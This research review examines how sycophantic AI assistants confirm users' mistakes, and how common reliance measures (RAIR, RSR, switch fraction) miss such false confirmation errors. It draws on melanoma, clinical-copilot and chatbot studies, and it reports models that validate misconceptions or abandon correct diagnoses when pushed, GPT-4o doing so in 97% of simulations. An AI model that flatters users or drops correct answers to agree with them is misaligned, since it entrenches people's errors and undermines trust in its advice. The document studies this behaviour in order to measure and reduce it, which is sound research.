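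Conlon and Schwardmann compared using a chatbot with using no AI, but their main results average over people who leaned the right way and those who leaned the wrong way. The closest they come to testing people who start out wrong is the 9.3% of cases in which participants had first misunderstood something about the task. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap between leanings by 0.36 standard deviations in these cases and by 0.19 in the rest. Confused participants may have benefited more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and someone can misread a question and still lean the right way.

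The effect also depends on how strongly the chatbot agrees. Bo's sycophantic chatbot was instructed to validate students' misconceptions, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot behaved much like the assistants people use. When they sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, about 65% were less sycophantic than their baseline. They also cite research by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues. In that research, standard models did not change people's attitudes, but models instructed to be sycophantic or challenging sometimes did. The harms found with specially prompted chatbots may therefore overstate what an ordinary assistant does in an average conversation. But even ordinary assistants sometimes endorse a mistake outright, and an average over many conversations is weak evidence about those cases.

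A leaning is also a weaker commitment than an answer. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had only picked a direction before using the chatbot and first named an amount afterwards, so they could change course without admitting a mistake. Bo's students had written down their theories, and participants in the self-diagnosis experiment had chosen a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it. People who have committed to an answer may give less weight to the opposing considerations that a mildly sycophantic chatbot still raises. None of these experiments varied the strength of the commitment, so this is a plausible guess.

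A leaning can't be marked right or wrong the way an answer can. Someone who leans towards a high estimate of a tax bill may be right about the direction and still badly wrong about the amount. The data show whether people moved away from their leaning, but not how many had a mistaken answer that the chatbot endorsed.

Finally, participants had to talk to the chatbot for at least two and a half minutes, even if it agreed with them immediately, and they could earn a bonus for staying engaged and on topic. By contrast, participants in the self-diagnosis experiment took under three seconds to confirm their choice after the AI agreed. Outside an experiment, part of the harm from sycophancy may come from people ending the conversation early. A doctor who types in "pneumonia" and reads that the findings fit may close the window before the assistant can mention a clot.

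### Do people like the agreement, and do they notice it?

People would have some protection from a sycophantic assistant if they disliked being agreed with or could tell when it was happening. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether people prefer such an assistant. They gave one assistant different instructions to create four versions. The baseline had no special instructions, two versions were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and the "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

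Two hundred people then used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and less trustworthy than the baseline. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline.

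These ratings do not mean that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy figures come from factual questions, while the ratings come from conversations about policy and emails, where the objective version may not have been any more accurate. People may have objected to how it disagreed. The version they talked to did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. But those who discussed policy with the objective version were more likely than baseline users to lose some confidence in their opinions, which could be useful on a contested question, even if unpleasant.

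Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that participants did not prefer a more sycophantic chatbot. They rated it slightly lower than the baseline on five-point scales, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. The two studies suggest that people are comfortable with roughly the amount of agreement that assistants already give. Developers who rely on user ratings would then have little reason to make assistants more or less sycophantic.

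People are poor at noticing the agreement even when it is extreme. Only seven of the 24 students in Bo and colleagues' experiment described a difference between the chatbots related to agreement. Five noticed other differences, such as the tone or the depth of the explanations, and twelve noticed none. The students rated the two chatbots similarly for helpfulness and reliability, but said that the less sycophantic one had offered more alternative ideas and that their programs had improved more with it. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences in the other ratings.

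Knowing about sycophancy in general does not seem to protect people from it. Half of the students said that chatbots they used outside the experiment gave inconsistent answers to agree with them, but most did not recognise the same behaviour while working on the task. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI responded to the chatbot's advice much like everyone else.

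Experience with AI may help somewhat. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, frequent users of AI moved further from their leanings than occasional users did. In Bo's study, the sycophantic chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of students who often used chatbots. Those students were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, though, so something else probably protected them. When students sensed that one chatbot had been less useful, many blamed themselves. One thought he had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because he had asked it uninformed questions.

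## How do the two failures show up in reliance data?

Researchers can look for the effects of both failures in records of each person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the person's final decision. They usually summarise these records with measures of reliance, most of which count only decisions where the person and the AI disagreed at first. Those measures capture automation bias, which starts with a disagreement, but miss sycophantic confirmation, in which the AI agrees with the person's first judgement.

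### Four measures of reliance

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two of the most common measures in 2023, as Casolin, Salim and Newell explain in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people accept a correction, and relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they keep a right answer when the AI contradicts it:

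RAIR = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

RSR = cases where the person kept the right answer / all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

The three-digit codes score the initial judgment, the advice and the final decision, in that order. RAIR is 011 / (011 + 010) and RSR is 101 / (101 + 100), so both range from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the AI has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while someone who always ignores it has the reverse. To score 1 on both, a person has to tell good advice from bad.

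The switch fraction leaves correctness out:

switch fraction = cases where the person switched to the AI's answer / all cases where they disagreed at first

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which divides how far a person moves their estimate by the distance between their initial estimate and the advice. If a pathologist and an AI both estimate 40% tumour cells, that distance is zero and the weight is undefined, whatever her final estimate. A small distance can make the weight misleadingly large. If the AI says 41% and she settles on 43%, the weight is 3, although she has moved only three percentage points.

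Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten used RAIR, nine used RSR and eight used the switch fraction, but only one used the weight of advice. (Their appendix prints the weight of advice upside down, which would give an infinite weight to someone who ignored the advice.)

When a question has more than two possible answers, a person and an AI can give different wrong answers. The switch fraction includes those cases, but RAIR and RSR do not. If both the person and the AI give the same wrong answer, none of the four measures includes the case.

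### Why researchers leave agreement out

The exclusion makes sense because, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) write in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, "reliance cannot be inferred whenever the initial human decision and AI advice are congruent". A doctor who thinks of pneumonia, hears "pneumonia" from the AI and prescribes antibiotics may have relied on the advice, or may have been going to prescribe them anyway. Two competent people working independently will also agree on most easy cases, so counting every match as reliance would greatly exaggerate it.

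Leaving agreement out also lets researchers separate two changes in behaviour that can cancel out in overall accuracy. Von Felten's team asked 46 laypeople to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants worked with two AI models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. The researchers selected 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, so both appeared equally accurate.

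With the balanced model, average RAIR was 0.55 and average RSR was 0.58. With the skewed model, RSR rose to 0.75 but RAIR fell to 0.12. Participants kept their right answers more often but almost stopped accepting corrections. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the errors followed a pattern and stopped trusting the model altogether.

The experiment also suggests that these measures can miss some of the AI's influence. As participants worked with the skewed model, they chose dengue more often even before they saw its advice on the next patient, apparently because its past advice had begun to shape their initial judgments. If a participant learns to answer "dengue" too readily, a wrong "dengue" from the AI matches her initial answer, so RSR excludes the case even though the AI influenced her.

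### What 1,508 melanoma decisions show

A melanoma experiment shows how many errors the exclusion can hide. In it, 109 physicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and, in a later session, with an AI's diagnosis and an explanation. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) counted all eight outcomes in *Reply to*, a response to a published comment on the experiment. The AI did not receive the physicians' answers, so any mistake it shared with them was coincidental.

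| Before the advice | Physician ended up right | Physician ended up wrong | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 795 | 58 | True confirmation error |
| Physician wrong, AI right | 199 | 160 | True conflict error |
| Physician right, AI wrong | 82 | 64 | False conflict error |
| Both wrong | 19 | 131 | False confirmation error |

The physicians accepted 199 of the AI's 359 valid corrections (RAIR = 55.4%) and resisted 82 of its 146 mistaken ones (RSR = 56.2%). The switch fraction is 263 / 505, or 52.1%.

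These figures describe only the 505 cases of initial disagreement, a third of the total. The other 1,003 decisions include all 131 false confirmation errors. These errors were about twice as common as the 64 false conflict errors and made up nearly a third of the 413 wrong final decisions. A report that gave only RAIR and RSR would omit them.

When physicians were wrong and the AI did not contradict them, they stayed wrong in 131 of 150 cases (87%), compared with 45% of cases when it did. The AI did not necessarily cause those 131 errors, since the physicians had made the same mistakes without it.

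Cases where the AI agreed with the physician also give a rough idea of how often physicians change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice. In these cases, physicians abandoned 6.8% of their right answers and corrected 12.7% of their wrong ones. The sessions were at least two weeks apart, so some physicians may simply have read the image differently the second time. When the AI contradicted them, they abandoned 43.8% of their right answers. A few of the 64 false conflict errors would probably have happened without the AI, but the switching seems too frequent to be mostly chance. The comparison isn't exact, because images on which a physician and an AI disagree may also be harder to read consistently.

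### Two meanings of over-reliance

An older measure, which Casolin and colleagues call the traditional view of reliance, does include false confirmation errors but doesn't separate them from automation bias. It counts a person as over-relying whenever their final answer matches wrong advice, whatever they thought before seeing it. Ten of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review used this measure.

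In the melanoma data, the AI was wrong 296 times. The physicians' final answer matched its mistake in 195 of those cases, an over-reliance rate of 65.9%. But in 131 of the 195, the physician had already given that answer on their own.

Raees and Papangelis also give a formula for over-reliance that divides the number of right answers people changed to wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements. By that formula, the same physicians over-relied in 64 of 505 cases, or 12.7%. Two papers could therefore report over-reliance of 66% and 13% from the same data. Most of the cases behind the 66% figure are false confirmations, which this formula excludes.

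### A hypothetical sycophantic AI

We can also use the melanoma data to calculate how sycophancy would change these measures, although the figures below are not experimental results. The calculation assumes that the AI saw each physician's answer and, in half of the cases where its own answer differed, switched to the physician's. It also assumes that the AI switched equally often when it was right and when it was wrong, and that physicians responded to agreement and disagreement at the same rates as before.

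The AI would then endorse about 180 of the 359 wrong answers that it had originally contradicted. It already shared 150 mistakes, so the person and the AI would both be wrong in about 330 cases. If 87% of those answers stay wrong, as before, there would be about 288 false confirmation errors. The AI would also endorse 73 right answers that it had originally contradicted.

| | Actual AI | Hypothetical sycophantic AI |
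|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| RSR | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Switch fraction | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| False conflict errors | 64 | 32 |
| True conflict errors | 160 | 80 |
| True confirmation errors | 58 | 63 |
| False confirmation errors | 131 | 288 |
| Over-reliance, traditional view | 65.9% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 72.6% | 69.3% |

Working alone, the physicians were right 66.2% of the time, so the sycophantic AI would provide only about half of the actual AI's benefit. Yet RAIR, RSR and the switch fraction would not change, because each is a rate among disagreements and the sycophantic AI would remove half of the disagreements evenly. The number of false conflict errors would halve, so someone who counted only those errors would conclude that the AI had become safer.

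That conclusion would be partly right. Physicians would keep about 27 right answers that they would otherwise have given up if the AI withheld its 73 mistaken objections. But it would also withhold 180 valid objections, which would leave about 77 more mistakes uncorrected, for a net increase of about 50 errors.

If an AI never disagreed with physicians, they would be right 66.0% of the time, no better than they were alone. This failure would be obvious because RAIR and RSR would be undefined, with zero in both denominators. An AI that dropped 90% of its objections would be almost as useless, but could still produce an RAIR of 55.4% and an RSR of 56.2%.

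Another measure, from Federico Cabitza and colleagues, has the same limitation. Their 2023 framework names all eight patterns and labels 000 "detrimental reliance". But its formula for automation bias, as Casolin and colleagues give it, is an odds ratio that compares the numbers of 100 and 101 cases, each relative to all decisions. In the melanoma data, the ratio would be 0.77 with the actual AI and 0.78 with the sycophantic one.

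The assumption that physicians' response rates stay constant may be wrong. Physicians who hear more agreement might come to trust the AI more and follow its remaining objections more readily, which would raise RAIR and lower RSR. An AI might also defer most often to physicians who sound certain. If those physicians are also the hardest to persuade, its remaining objections would go to more persuadable physicians, and RAIR would rise even as the AI withheld more corrections. The measures can therefore rise or fall under sycophancy, so an improvement does not rule it out.

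### What traces does sycophancy leave?

The clearest sign of sycophancy in a complete record of all three steps is that the advice agrees with the initial judgment more often.

| | Actual AI | Hypothetical sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matches physician's initial judgment | 66.5% | 83.3% |
| Final decision matches advice | 78.8% | 85.0% |
| AI accuracy overall | 80.4% | 73.3% |
| AI accuracy when physician was initially right | 85.4% | 92.7% |
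| AI accuracy when physician was initially wrong | 70.5% | 35.3% |

More agreement between physicians and the AI is weak evidence of sycophancy on its own, because two good decision-makers should usually agree. A rise in the share of final decisions that match the advice is even more ambiguous, because it could occur either when physicians follow the AI more often or when the AI has started adjusting its advice to match their views.

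Splitting the AI's accuracy by whether the physician was right is more informative. Sycophancy raises the AI's accuracy when the user is right and lowers it when the user is wrong. In the hypothetical case, this widens the gap between the two accuracy rates from 15 percentage points to 57.

But the actual AI had a gap of 15 points without any sycophancy. Wies and colleagues describe the AI's correctness and the physicians' as independent because the physicians made their first diagnosis without its advice. Neither influenced the other's first answer, but their errors were still correlated, presumably because some images were hard for both. Both were wrong in 150 cases, compared with about 100 expected if their errors had been statistically independent.

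An auditor therefore can't treat a gap as proof of sycophancy, or set a threshold that works for every task. If the AI dropped only one objection in ten, its accuracy would be 86.8% when the physician was right and 63.5% when the physician was wrong. That 23-point gap could just as easily come from an independent AI working on a harder set of images. Even the 35.3% accuracy in the hypothetical case, which is worse than guessing between two answers, could occur without sycophancy if a feature of the images misled both people and the AI.

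Only rerunning the cases without giving the AI the physicians' answers would show how many false confirmation errors were sycophantic and how many were coincidental. In the hypothetical case, its diagnosis would then be correct in about 180 of the 330 cases where both the AI and the physician had been wrong. About 157 of the 288 false confirmation errors would be sycophantic and 131 coincidental.

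The auditor would also need to rerun cases that ended well. The AI's 73 unearned endorsements of right answers came from the same tendency to defer. An audit limited to errors would miss them, so it would underestimate how often the AI deferred and might overestimate how much harm this did.

### Which outcomes should researchers count?

In a comment on the melanoma experiment, Rita Rosenbacke, Åsa Melhus and David Stuckler asked for attention to three errors (false confirmation, false conflict and true conflict) and for separate analyses of the best and worst physicians. In their reply, Wies and colleagues agreed that these mattered but argued that the three errors give an incomplete picture. They added the true confirmation error, in which a physician abandons a right answer that the AI shares, and the four outcomes that end in a correct decision.

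A count of errors means little without the number of opportunities to make them, which is why the correct outcomes matter. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that AI helped "stamp out" true conflict errors among the lowest-performing clinicians. But Wies and colleagues replied that the 20 weakest physicians had rejected 52 of the 104 valid corrections they received, an error rate of 50%. The rate for all physicians was 44.6%, which is 1 minus RAIR.

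Both teams agreed that the best physicians were less accurate with the AI. Wies and colleagues' counts for the two groups also show what RAIR and RSR can hide.

| | 15 strongest physicians | 20 weakest physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 205 | 272 |
| Accuracy alone | 87.3% | 46.7% |
| Accuracy with AI | 81.5% | 63.6% |
| RAIR | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| RSR | 53.8% | 75.0% |
| False conflict errors | 12 | 6 |
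| False confirmation errors | 12 | 37 |

The weakest physicians scored about as well as the strongest, or better, on RAIR and RSR. But they made six times as many false confirmation errors as false conflict errors, while the strongest made equal numbers of each. Weak physicians have fewer right answers that wrong advice can overturn and more mistakes that it can confirm. A remedy that only helped people defend their right answers could have prevented at most six of the weakest group's errors.

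The changes in accuracy are less certain than they look in the table. The researchers grouped the physicians by accuracy, and each physician contributed only about 14 decisions. If the ranking used these same decisions, some physicians in the strongest group had probably been lucky and would have done worse the second time even without AI, while some in the weakest group had probably been unlucky and would have improved. The RSR figures are also based on only 26 and 24 cases.

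Rosenbacke and colleagues also cited earlier research that traced true conflict errors to distrust of AI systems that do not explain themselves. Wies and colleagues considered this confirmed because, in the same 359 cases, physicians made 170 such errors without AI explanations and 160 with them. A difference of ten errors is weak support for attributing the errors to distrust, and most of them remained when the AI explained itself.

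Counting all eight outcomes seems better, because readers can then calculate RAIR, RSR, either version of over-reliance and the number of false confirmation errors. But the counts do not separate sycophantic from coincidental confirmation, and on questions with more than two answers, they do not show whether a person and an AI that were both wrong had given the same wrong answer.

Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, adopted the eight-outcome scheme in a study of lung cancer. Ten lung cancer specialists and ten other physicians predicted whether immunotherapy would at least keep patients' tumours from growing, first without an AI and then with one. Each physician assessed ten patients, for a total of 200 assessments. The AI used clinical and blood data, not the physicians' predictions, so any confirmation in this study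 was also coincidental.

Accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. Physicians followed 74.5% of the AI's correct suggestions, but specialists also followed 72.2% of its incorrect ones and the others followed 63.6%. How much of this reliance on incorrect suggestions was automation bias depends on which cases the percentages cover. If they cover only cases of initial disagreement, RSR was 27.8% for the specialists and 36.4% for the others. If they cover all incorrect suggestions, they include mistakes the physicians had already made.

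The AI also made the physicians agree more with one another. One specialist and one other physician assessed each patient, and Prelaj and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose from 0.11 without the AI to 0.48 with it, a far larger change than the eight-point gain in accuracy. Some of the new agreement must have come from pairs who adopted the AI's wrong prediction or kept a mistake the AI also made. A hospital that asks a second physician to check the first would learn less from their agreement if both had consulted the same AI.

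## Why do studies of automation bias often miss sycophantic confirmation?

Most experiments on automation bias give people advice that cannot depend on what they think. This makes it easier to show that wrong advice changed someone's mind, but it rules out sycophancy.

### Advice that cannot respond to the user

In many experiments, researchers write the advice before participants arrive. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI. Dratsch's mammogram experiment also used one, and 12 of its suggestions were deliberately wrong. A radiologist who already favoured another category could not have changed the suggestion.

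Studies that use a real AI can still miss sycophantic confirmation. Researchers have mostly tested reliance measures on classification tasks, where a system typically takes an image or a patient's data and returns a label, so the user has nowhere to enter an opinion. Raees and Papangelis note that reliance on generative AI, including chatbots, has been studied much less.

When researchers plant wrong advice, it also tends to contradict participants more often than it confirms their mistakes. To see people give up right answers, researchers need cases that people usually get right. Suppose participants working alone would answer 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. If the AI gives the wrong answer to all 100, it contradicts a right answer 80 times and confirms a mistake 20 times. None of those 20 confirmations is sycophantic, because the AI would have given the same answer whatever the participant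 thought.

A similar practice is common in research on whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments that assigned an AI to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. This even split makes right and wrong arguments easier to compare, but an AI that is assigned a side cannot choose to agree with the user.

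Recchia and colleagues instead let 192 people talk freely to GPT-3.5 about four difficult two-choice questions each. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered three of every four correctly when asked directly. Before the conversation, participants gave their own answer and estimated the probability that it was right. They were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, still below the model's 75%.

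The model did not always stick to its direct answer. In 72 conversations, the participant ended up right although the direct answer had been wrong, and in 20 of these the model had supported the right answer during the chat. The averages imply that in roughly 100 other conversations, the participant ended up wrong although the direct answer had been right. Some of these participants may have rejected good advice, while others may have persuaded the model to agree with their mistake. The researchers closely read only the first group of 72 conversations, so they could not distinguish these possibilities.

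Many studies, including Dratsch's, also do not record participants' judgments before showing them the AI's advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did, but the review included only studies that measured appropriate reliance, and many of those measures require an initial judgment.

Even researchers who record people's initial judgments usually analyse only the cases where the AI disagreed. For example, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, records each person's guess before revealing the AI's suggestions, then tracks who switched to a better or worse answer. People alone got little more than a third of the questions right, so most of their guesses were mistakes that an AI could confirm.

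A study that ends after one exchange cannot detect whether an AI will abandon a correct answer when the user argues against it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, simulated clinicians who argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis after the model had chosen the right one. A one-exchange study would have recorded only the first, correct answer. GPT-4o then switched to the wrong diagnosis in 97% of these simulations, while versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering did so in 5.6% to 7.3%.

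### Doctors who match advice they never saw

To estimate how often people who seem to follow wrong AI advice would have made the same error without it, researchers can generate advice and hide it from some participants. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) did this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* with 13 family doctors from the Madrid health service. Each doctor held 20 voice consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. An AI copilot produced possible diagnoses during every consultation, but the researchers randomly decided whether the doctor could see them.

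The copilot helped overall. After adjustment, doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see its suggestions and in 62.3% when they could not. The table covers the consultations in which the copilot's main suggestion was wrong.

| Doctor's first diagnosis | Wrong suggestion shown | Wrong suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the wrong suggestion | 29 (57%) | 19 (40%) |
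| Correct | 6 (12%) | 14 (30%) |
| Wrong in another way | 16 (31%) | 14 (30%) |
| Total | 51 | 47 |

Doctors' answers matched the wrong advice 57% of the time when it was displayed and 40% of the time when it was hidden. Without the hidden suggestions, a reader might have concluded that doctors followed wrong advice 57% of the time. At the 40% rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have occurred anyway, leaving about eight attributable to the display. The adjusted difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +36.8), and the display may have had no effect or may have caused most of the matches.

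The numbers of correct diagnoses in the table are all correct first diagnoses minus those that matched a correct suggestion. They point towards some automation bias. Doctors were right less often when the wrong suggestion was visible, and the shortfall of about nine correct diagnoses is close to the eight extra matches with the wrong suggestion. Other kinds of mistake were about equally common in both groups. However, the counts are small and unadjusted, and they include the same doctors and cases repeatedly.

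The trial did not record what doctors thought before the copilot's suggestions appeared, so it can't show which of the 29 matches replaced a correct diagnosis. The comparison is also not fully randomised, because the copilot made its suggestions after the random assignment. When visible, the copilot proposed questions to ask, which could change the conversation and its later suggestions.

Even the hidden suggestions were not fully independent of the doctor. The copilot had only the conversation to work from, and the doctor chose the questions, so the doctor's opinion could shape the advice without being stated. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may ask about cough and fever but not about a swollen calf. The copilot may then suggest pneumonia because nobody has mentioned the evidence for a clot.

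The 40% of matches with hidden suggestions may therefore include mistakes that the doctor passed on to the copilot, as well as mistakes that each would have made alone. Running the copilot again on the full case descriptions would help separate the two kinds of mistake.

### Are these just omission errors?

One objection is that automation bias research already covers sycophantic confirmation under omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the aid failed to flag. The doctor with pneumonia in mind seems to fit this category, because he got no warning about a clot and so did not look for one.

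The effect on the person may well be similar. *Black Box Warning* quotes a claim by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to seek other diagnostic information. That could apply to both an alarm that stays silent and a chatbot that agrees. The chatbot may discourage checking more than the alarm does, because it gives reasons for the mistake.

In Skitka's flight simulation, the aid failed to announce the same six events whatever the student believed, whereas a sycophantic AI omits a warning because of the user's beliefs.

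A monitoring aid misses events it cannot detect, so engineers can find its omissions by testing the aid alone. A sycophantic AI may easily pass the same test because its omissions occur where its user is mistaken. A second doctor who consults the same monitoring aid also gets no alert, but one who tells the AI a different theory may get a different answer.

Sycophancy can therefore lead to an omission error, when a person fails to act because a sycophantic AI didn't prompt them. But an experiment that sets in advance which alarms will be missing can't show whether an AI would have raised them for someone else.

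### No AI or independent advice?

The apparent harm from a sycophantic AI also depends on what researchers compare it with. Suppose 100 people each start with a wrong answer. If they reconsider without AI, five correct themselves and the other 95 are 60% sure of their wrong answers. With a sycophantic AI, five again correct themselves, but the other 95 are 80% sure. With an AI that never saw their answers, 50 correct themselves.

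The sycophantic AI causes no more errors than having no AI, but it raises confidence in the mistakes by 20 percentage points (entrenchment). It also leaves 45 more people wrong than independent advice does (missed corrections). A study that compared it only with no AI and recorded only answers would find no harm.

The more sycophantic chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested also looked almost harmless if one compared only the choices people made with and without it. But their experiment cannot show the full harm of sycophancy, because even the baseline chatbot usually had information about which way the person was leaning, so neither chatbot gave independent advice.

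*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared advice from a language model, advice from a person and no advice before a donation decision. Participants rated the model as more sycophantic than the human adviser, but neither kind of advice changed their decisions. Confidence averaged 82.7 with the model and 78.7 without advice. This difference was not statistically significant, but the evidence that confidence was unchanged was also weak. These comparisons do not show what participants would have done after talking to a less sycophantic model.

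The two comparisons are useful for different decisions. A hospital deciding whether to introduce an AI needs to know how its doctors perform without one. If it already plans to use an AI and is deciding whether to show it the doctor's opinion, it needs the comparison with advice the AI gives without seeing that opinion.

### Sycophancy studies without a decision or a correct answer

Research on sycophancy often has the opposite gap, because it measures how an AI responds to a mistaken user but not whether a person then makes a worse decision. Manoranjan and colleagues introduce their study with the case of Joe, who refused treatment after an AI supported his mistaken beliefs. He still refused after two doctors contradicted the AI, which had misdescribed their research. In the study, another AI played the patient, so the study couldn't measure whether a person would refuse treatment.

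Lopez and colleagues' main experiment has the same limitation, although it measures the AI's side of the problem well. They gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight models, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning. An expert's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in one condition and omitted it in another, as if the clinician had not thought of it. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis.

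The misleading list reduced how often models included the correct diagnosis in their own lists by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The change ranged from a 29.8-point drop for GPT-4o to a 0.2-point gain for one version of Gemini 3 Pro. Each model also assessed every case alone, so the drop measures the effect of the clinician's reasoning and excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway. But no clinician read the answers and made a final diagnosis. Some clinicians would have ignored the correct diagnosis even if the model had listed it, and others might have thought of it themselves.

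Studies with human participants often lack a correct answer. Naveed and Fain recorded people's opinions and confidence before each policy conversation, but nobody can mark an opinion on the four-day week right or wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) came closer to having a correct answer. It used personal conflicts in which most people judged the user to be in the wrong but GPT-4o did not, although a consensus about blame is a weaker standard than a scan that shows a clot.

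*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used none. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one narrowed the gap between people's willingness to seek advice from AI and from friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Feeling understood accounted for much of this effect, but greater certainty did not. Because personal advice has no answer key, the study could not count missed corrections.

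### A design that could detect both failures

An experiment could measure both failures by randomizing whether the AI receives the person's first answer. Each participant would answer a question with a known solution and state their confidence. One group would then consult an AI that had received their answer, a second would consult the same AI but it would not have their answer, and a third would reconsider alone. Everyone would answer again and restate their confidence, and could check other sources.

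| First answer | AI saw the answer, compared with AI did not | AI did not see the answer, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Extra final mistakes are missed corrections | Fewer final mistakes are the benefit of independent advice |
| Right | Fewer lost answers are a benefit of sycophancy | Extra lost answers are automation bias |

A third comparison would test for entrenchment. Among people whose first answer was wrong, it would compare those who consulted the AI that saw their answer with those who had no AI. If the AI entrenched mistakes, the people who consulted it would become more confident in their wrong answers, or check them less, than the people without it. The questions would have to be hard enough that people often started wrong, but not so hard that few started with a right answer they might abandon.

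Random assignment matters because people choose what they tell an AI. Those who volunteer an opinion may be surer of it than those who do not, so they might change their minds less often even if the AI gave both groups the same advice.

The experiment could need a very large sample. Suppose the AI alone corrects 70% of people's mistakes and people accept half of its corrections. Suppose also that seeing the person's answer lowers the AI's accuracy by 5.4 points, the average drop in Lopez's experiment. Researchers would then need about 5,000 wrong first answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the harm. For a drop as large as GPT-4o's, they would need about 150.

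Researchers could reduce these numbers by generating the AI's reply both with and without the person's answer, then randomly choosing which one to show. When both replies give the same answer, it matters little which one the person sees, so researchers need a human decision only when the replies differ. A few dozen such cases might be enough, though researchers might have to screen several hundred wrong first answers to find them. Repeating the runs would show how often the AI's answer changes by chance.

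This design is a proposal, since no published experiment appears to have combined all of these steps. Some studies come close:

- *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) recorded people's initial rankings in a survival exercise, which contained an average of 2.21 items that were not in the reference solution. People with more of these errors got advice with more errors, and final performance was worse when the assistant repeated a larger share of them. But these are associations, and an item that misleads a person may also mislead an AI that has not seen their ranking.
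- *From Tool to Teammate* randomly assigned clinicians to use AI as a first opinion, to use it as a second opinion or to work with conventional resources. Both AI groups outperformed the third, and the three-point difference between them was not significant. Changing the order also changes whether clinicians commit to a view before they see the advice, so it does not isolate the effect of letting the AI see that view.
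- *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* recorded people's guesses about a hidden rule and gave one group examples chosen without regard to them. But its chatbot supplied examples and not answers of its own, so the experiment could not show people giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

The proposed design works best for a single reply. In a longer conversation, participants whose answers the AI has not seen may tell it what they think or reveal it through their questions, as the doctors in the copilot trial could. Researchers could handle this by measuring the effect of the first reply before letting the conversation continue.

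## Do the remedies for automation bias help when the AI agrees with a mistake?

Most remedies for automation bias try to make people less ready to accept wrong advice. If a remedy works, someone who started with the right answer keeps it. But if the AI has endorsed someone's mistake, resisting the advice doesn't help, because their own answer is the same wrong one. They also have to doubt their own answer and find the right one elsewhere. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies with advice that took no account of the user's opinion, so there is little direct evidence of how they affect sycophantic confirmation.

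### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a doctor has to write down a diagnosis, such as "blood clot", before she can open the AI's answer, she at least forms a view of her own. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose in hospitals.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried the idea with AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. In some conditions, a simulated AI immediately gave its suggestion and an explanation. In others, participants had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or make their own choice before seeing it, which they could then revise.

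With these obstacles, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when the suggestion and explanation appeared at once. They still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. On average, the benefit was larger for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking.

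*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people low in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking).

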